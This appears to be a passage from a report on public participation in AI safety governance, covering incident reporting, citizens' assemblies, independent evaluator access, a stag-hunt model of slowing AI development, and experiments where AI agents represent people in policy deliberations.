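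Developers should not be the only ones to choose the reviewers. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that research on AI and democracy focuses too much on assemblies drawn by lot and should look at lasting publics instead. Unions and professional associations are lasting publics, and they could nominate practitioners. The farmworkers' union, for example, had members across the country who knew how people really used 2,4,5-T. Such groups have their own interests, so assessors would need to check their claims.

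Incident reporting would let outsiders contribute without delaying a release. In US aviation, for example, NASA has collected confidential safety reports from pilots and others on behalf of the regulator since 1976. The regulator waives some penalties for people who report their own unintentional mistakes. For AI, a rule might require the developer to repeat a safety test within two weeks if three unconnected people report the same serious failure.

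Most reports would not be useful. Suppose 10,000 arrive in a month and ten reveal a dangerous fault. If the first screening catches eight of the ten but also passes 2% of the others, investigators will have about 208 reports to examine, of which only eight matter. That may be worthwhile if each check means rerunning an automated test, but not if it takes a team a week. A competitor could also submit false reports, which is a reason to require evidence such as a conversation log.

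Panels that set thresholds are slower. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* describes a civic assembly in Snohomish County, Washington, where 40 residents met over three weekends, put in more than 1,000 hours in total, and approved 35 recommendations on how the county should use AI. No developer would repeat this for every model, but a panel could meet once every year or two to set a threshold that applies to many releases. Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) suggests another saving, which is to have a body pay existing assemblies to take up questions about AI. A standing climate assembly, for example, could consider AI's environmental effects.

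Nesta, a British innovation charity, has designed a pilot in which members of the public judge whether the risks of particular AI tools are socially acceptable. It plans to cover one tool for central government and one for local authorities, and to summarise the verdicts in a label for public-sector staff. Asking about a named tool with known benefits should give more useful answers than asking about AI in general. The Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a pause in developing the most powerful AI, is funding the pilot. A company whose tool got a bad label would certainly cite this as a sign of bias, although the funding does not mean that the result will be biased. Funding such panels jointly, with money from developers as well as their critics, would make that complaint harder to sustain.

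The closest model for citizen review of safety cases is a three-step procedure, described by the council, that the sociologist Ortwin Renn and his colleagues used in western Europe for decisions such as where to put a landfill. Interest groups first listed every outcome they cared about. Technical experts then estimated how each option would affect those outcomes, and recorded video testimony explaining where they disagreed. Finally, panels of citizens watched the testimony, questioned experts until they were satisfied, and made recommendations without being asked to agree on the science.

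A panel reviewing a safety case could similarly ask whether the developer had answered the grid operators' objections, or had assumed in one chapter something it doubted in another. The panel could not tell whether a test had measured a model's abilities properly. Secrecy would make its task harder, because a developer can remove an embarrassing passage and claim it was dangerous to publish. The council recommended asking whether anyone can review a claim of confidentiality. An independent evaluator with full access could review such claims for the panel, checking whether the missing passages were dangerous and whether removing them had changed the conclusion.

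### Which tasks suit an assembly?

Xiyue's blog post *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* (August 2026) considers four tasks a government might give a citizens' assembly. Xiyue concludes that assemblies are well suited to saying what society values and how much risk it will accept, and to judging afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately, but badly suited to diagnosing a technical incident, which takes speed and specialised knowledge and may involve dangerous information. The fourth task, choosing how to respond to an emergency, also needs speed, so Xiyue suggests that an assembly should set limits in advance on what officials can do. For example, an assembly might decide that an official may order a company to switch off a model for three days but must then justify the order in public.

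This division of labour is sensible for people chosen by lot, but people outside an AI developer can also diagnose incidents. Hugging Face's security staff did much of the early work on the July 2026 break-in from outside OpenAI. If a government sought public input only by giving an assembly the two suitable tasks, it would miss what such practitioners know.

The tasks also do not cover everything an assembly might do. For example, reviewing a safety case before release means judging an argument about facts, but without the urgency of an emergency. An assembly with several weeks and good advisers might do this reasonably well, though nobody has tested it on a case about catastrophic risk.

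### Would a rival believe the evaluators?

Outside evaluators gained much better access to frontier models in the autumn of 2026. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI to improve more slowly and promised independent evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same promise within hours. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six METR staff now had such access. The company cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each for an agreed scope of work. The four groups publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

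Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, argued in their September essay that such evaluators can check whether a developer is keeping to an agreed pace but cannot reassure its rivals. Developers engage the evaluators and define the risk thresholds they use, so a competitor may doubt the result, and the Chinese government has even more reason to doubt a report on an American company. CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) likewise describes evaluators as acting on behalf of the companies whose systems they audit.

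METR's right to publish without a veto partly answers this criticism. Anthropic has compared the arrangement to resident bank examiners, but unlike METR, bank examiners work for a regulator and have a legal right of access.

Landemore and Tang see the race between AI developers, and the race between the United States and China, as a stag hunt. In this game, hunters can catch a stag only if they all keep to their posts, but each can catch a hare alone. They all prefer the stag, and a hunter settles for a hare only after losing faith in the others. In the analogy, catching the stag means slowing AI down together, so the players need assurance more than force. Landemore and Tang say that assurance requires both verification and a witness everyone finds credible. For that role, they propose a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both developers and governments.

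Whether assurance is enough depends on the payoffs. Suppose a country gets 4 points if it and its rival both slow down, 0 if it slows down alone, and 3 if it races, whatever its rival does. It does better on average by slowing down if it thinks its rival is more than 75% likely to do the same, and a credible witness could raise its confidence above that level. But if racing while its rival slows down is worth 5 points, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does, so a witness would not change the country's decision.

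Landemore and Tang assume that a temporary lead is worth less than a shared slowdown because the lead might ruin everyone. If ruin counts as zero, a lead otherwise worth 5 points falls below the slowdown's 4 only when the chance of ruin is more than 20%. If ruin is much worse than zero, a smaller chance is enough. Two governments with different estimates of catastrophic risk may therefore disagree about whether they are in a stag hunt, so the proposal depends partly on a risk assessment that both can accept.

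An assembly would also have to rely on technical evaluators, since its members could not detect an undeclared training run. It could make those evaluators more independent by choosing them and setting the thresholds they use. Even then, governments may trust their own inspectors more than strangers chosen by lot. Under a 1987 treaty on nuclear missiles, American inspectors watched the gates of a Soviet missile factory and Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah, so neither side had to find a neutral witness. An assembly might be more useful for deciding what pace of AI development is acceptable than for convincing one government that another is keeping to it.

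Landemore thinks the world may not have time to wait for a global assembly to be organised. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, published a month before her essay with Tang, she proposed beginning with an online consultation run through the leading chatbots, which could within months produce a draft statement of what people want from AI. Live online discussions would then test the draft, and national assemblies would follow, then a global one. She concedes that chatbot users may not represent humanity, that the models have unusual values of their own, and that a few companies control them. The result would carry moral weight but would not be legally binding.

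The quick version therefore depends on companies that the September proposal would keep at a distance. The quick version's questions are also about what people want AI to do and who should govern it, so the answers would mostly be preferences.

### What happens to the advice?

The Citizens' Track, a campaign for public participation in international AI governance, would hold the discussion in many local assemblies. *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, a summary published by the Social Science Research Council, proposes that international forums create "docking points" where they would hear and respond to evidence from public deliberations around the world. It lists the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance and the 2027 AI summit in Geneva as opportunities. According to Connected by Data's *A Citizens' Track on AI Governance*, the organisers were holding workshops in September 2026 to design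 a toolkit for community assemblies.

Most of the campaign's case is about legitimacy and accountability, but it also gives a substantive reason for local assemblies. According to the summary, evidence on AI often lags behind AI's effects and fails to represent much of the world's population. For example, a community might report that a model's safeguards fail in the local language, and evaluators could check that. But when hundreds of assemblies merge their reports into a page for a summit, a general call for inclusive AI may replace the specific failure, so the organisers would need to send such reports to evaluators directly.

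Officials can also ignore the advice altogether. Politicians overturned the conclusions reached in two of the council's own examples, the negotiation on drinking water and a California project that had ranked environmental risks with help from the public. The council suggested that governments might declare some results binding in advance, or set up lasting forums that monitor what officials do with the advice.

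An AI developer is unlikely to let a panel decide whether it can release a model. It could more easily promise to check every specific factual claim a panel or practitioner makes and publish what it finds. A company may have good reasons to reject a preference, such as a conflict with what another panel wants, but it has less excuse for not checking a report that a control room alarm does not work.

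### Could AI agents stand in for the public?

Simulated participants would be much faster and cheaper than real ones. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, tested AI agents that interview a person and then represent that person in a discussion with other agents. They suggest that agents could also take part when companies or governments cannot share private information with the public.

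In the main test with real people, 746 participants tried three ways of helping to divide an AI safety budget among four priorities. They took part directly in a discussion with AI agents, sent an agent to represent them, or gave their views to a single AI model that wrote the policy alone. Most preferred to take part directly. Sending an agent came second. It closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single model and direct participation, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness.

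The researchers also ran nearly 6,000 discussions between agents representing invented people. Agents had more influence on the budget if they were instructed to write longer messages, be less cooperative or state their preferences in numbers. They also had more influence if they spoke later or ran on Claude Opus 5. People who know how to instruct an agent could therefore gain more influence than people who do not. Weinberg (2026) warns that democratic institutions are not yet able to govern this kind of deliberation. If agents discussed a secret safety case, the people they represented could not check what the agents had said on their behalf.

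Simulated people may also agree too easily. In an earlier experiment, agents wrote policies for controlling large groups of AI agents. All 1,000 discussions ended at the earliest possible point because the agents had already agreed. Real grid operators and AI developers would probably have disagreed about something. Anthis and colleagues switched to budgets because participants cannot give more to one priority without taking it from another. In an essay for the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*, Liz Barry and Joseph Gubbels criticise simulations that replace citizens' own voices.

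None of these experiments tested whether agents could supply lay knowledge, because dividing a budget is a matter of preference. An agent playing a nurse can draw on what nurses have written, and may well suggest a hazard that an assessor has overlooked. But it cannot know that the backup generator at a particular hospital has never carried a full load unless someone has recorded it, and it might invent such a detail convincingly. Researchers could compare the two by giving real and simulated operators the same scenario, inspecting the site to check their claims, and counting how many correct facts each group added to the assessment.

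An agent that interviews a real operator can pass on something that nobody has written down. Landemore notes that Anthropic used an AI interviewer in 2025 to question nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries within a week. An assessor could use a similar interviewer to ask a thousand control-room staff which alarms they ignore, and then send an engineer to check some of the answers.
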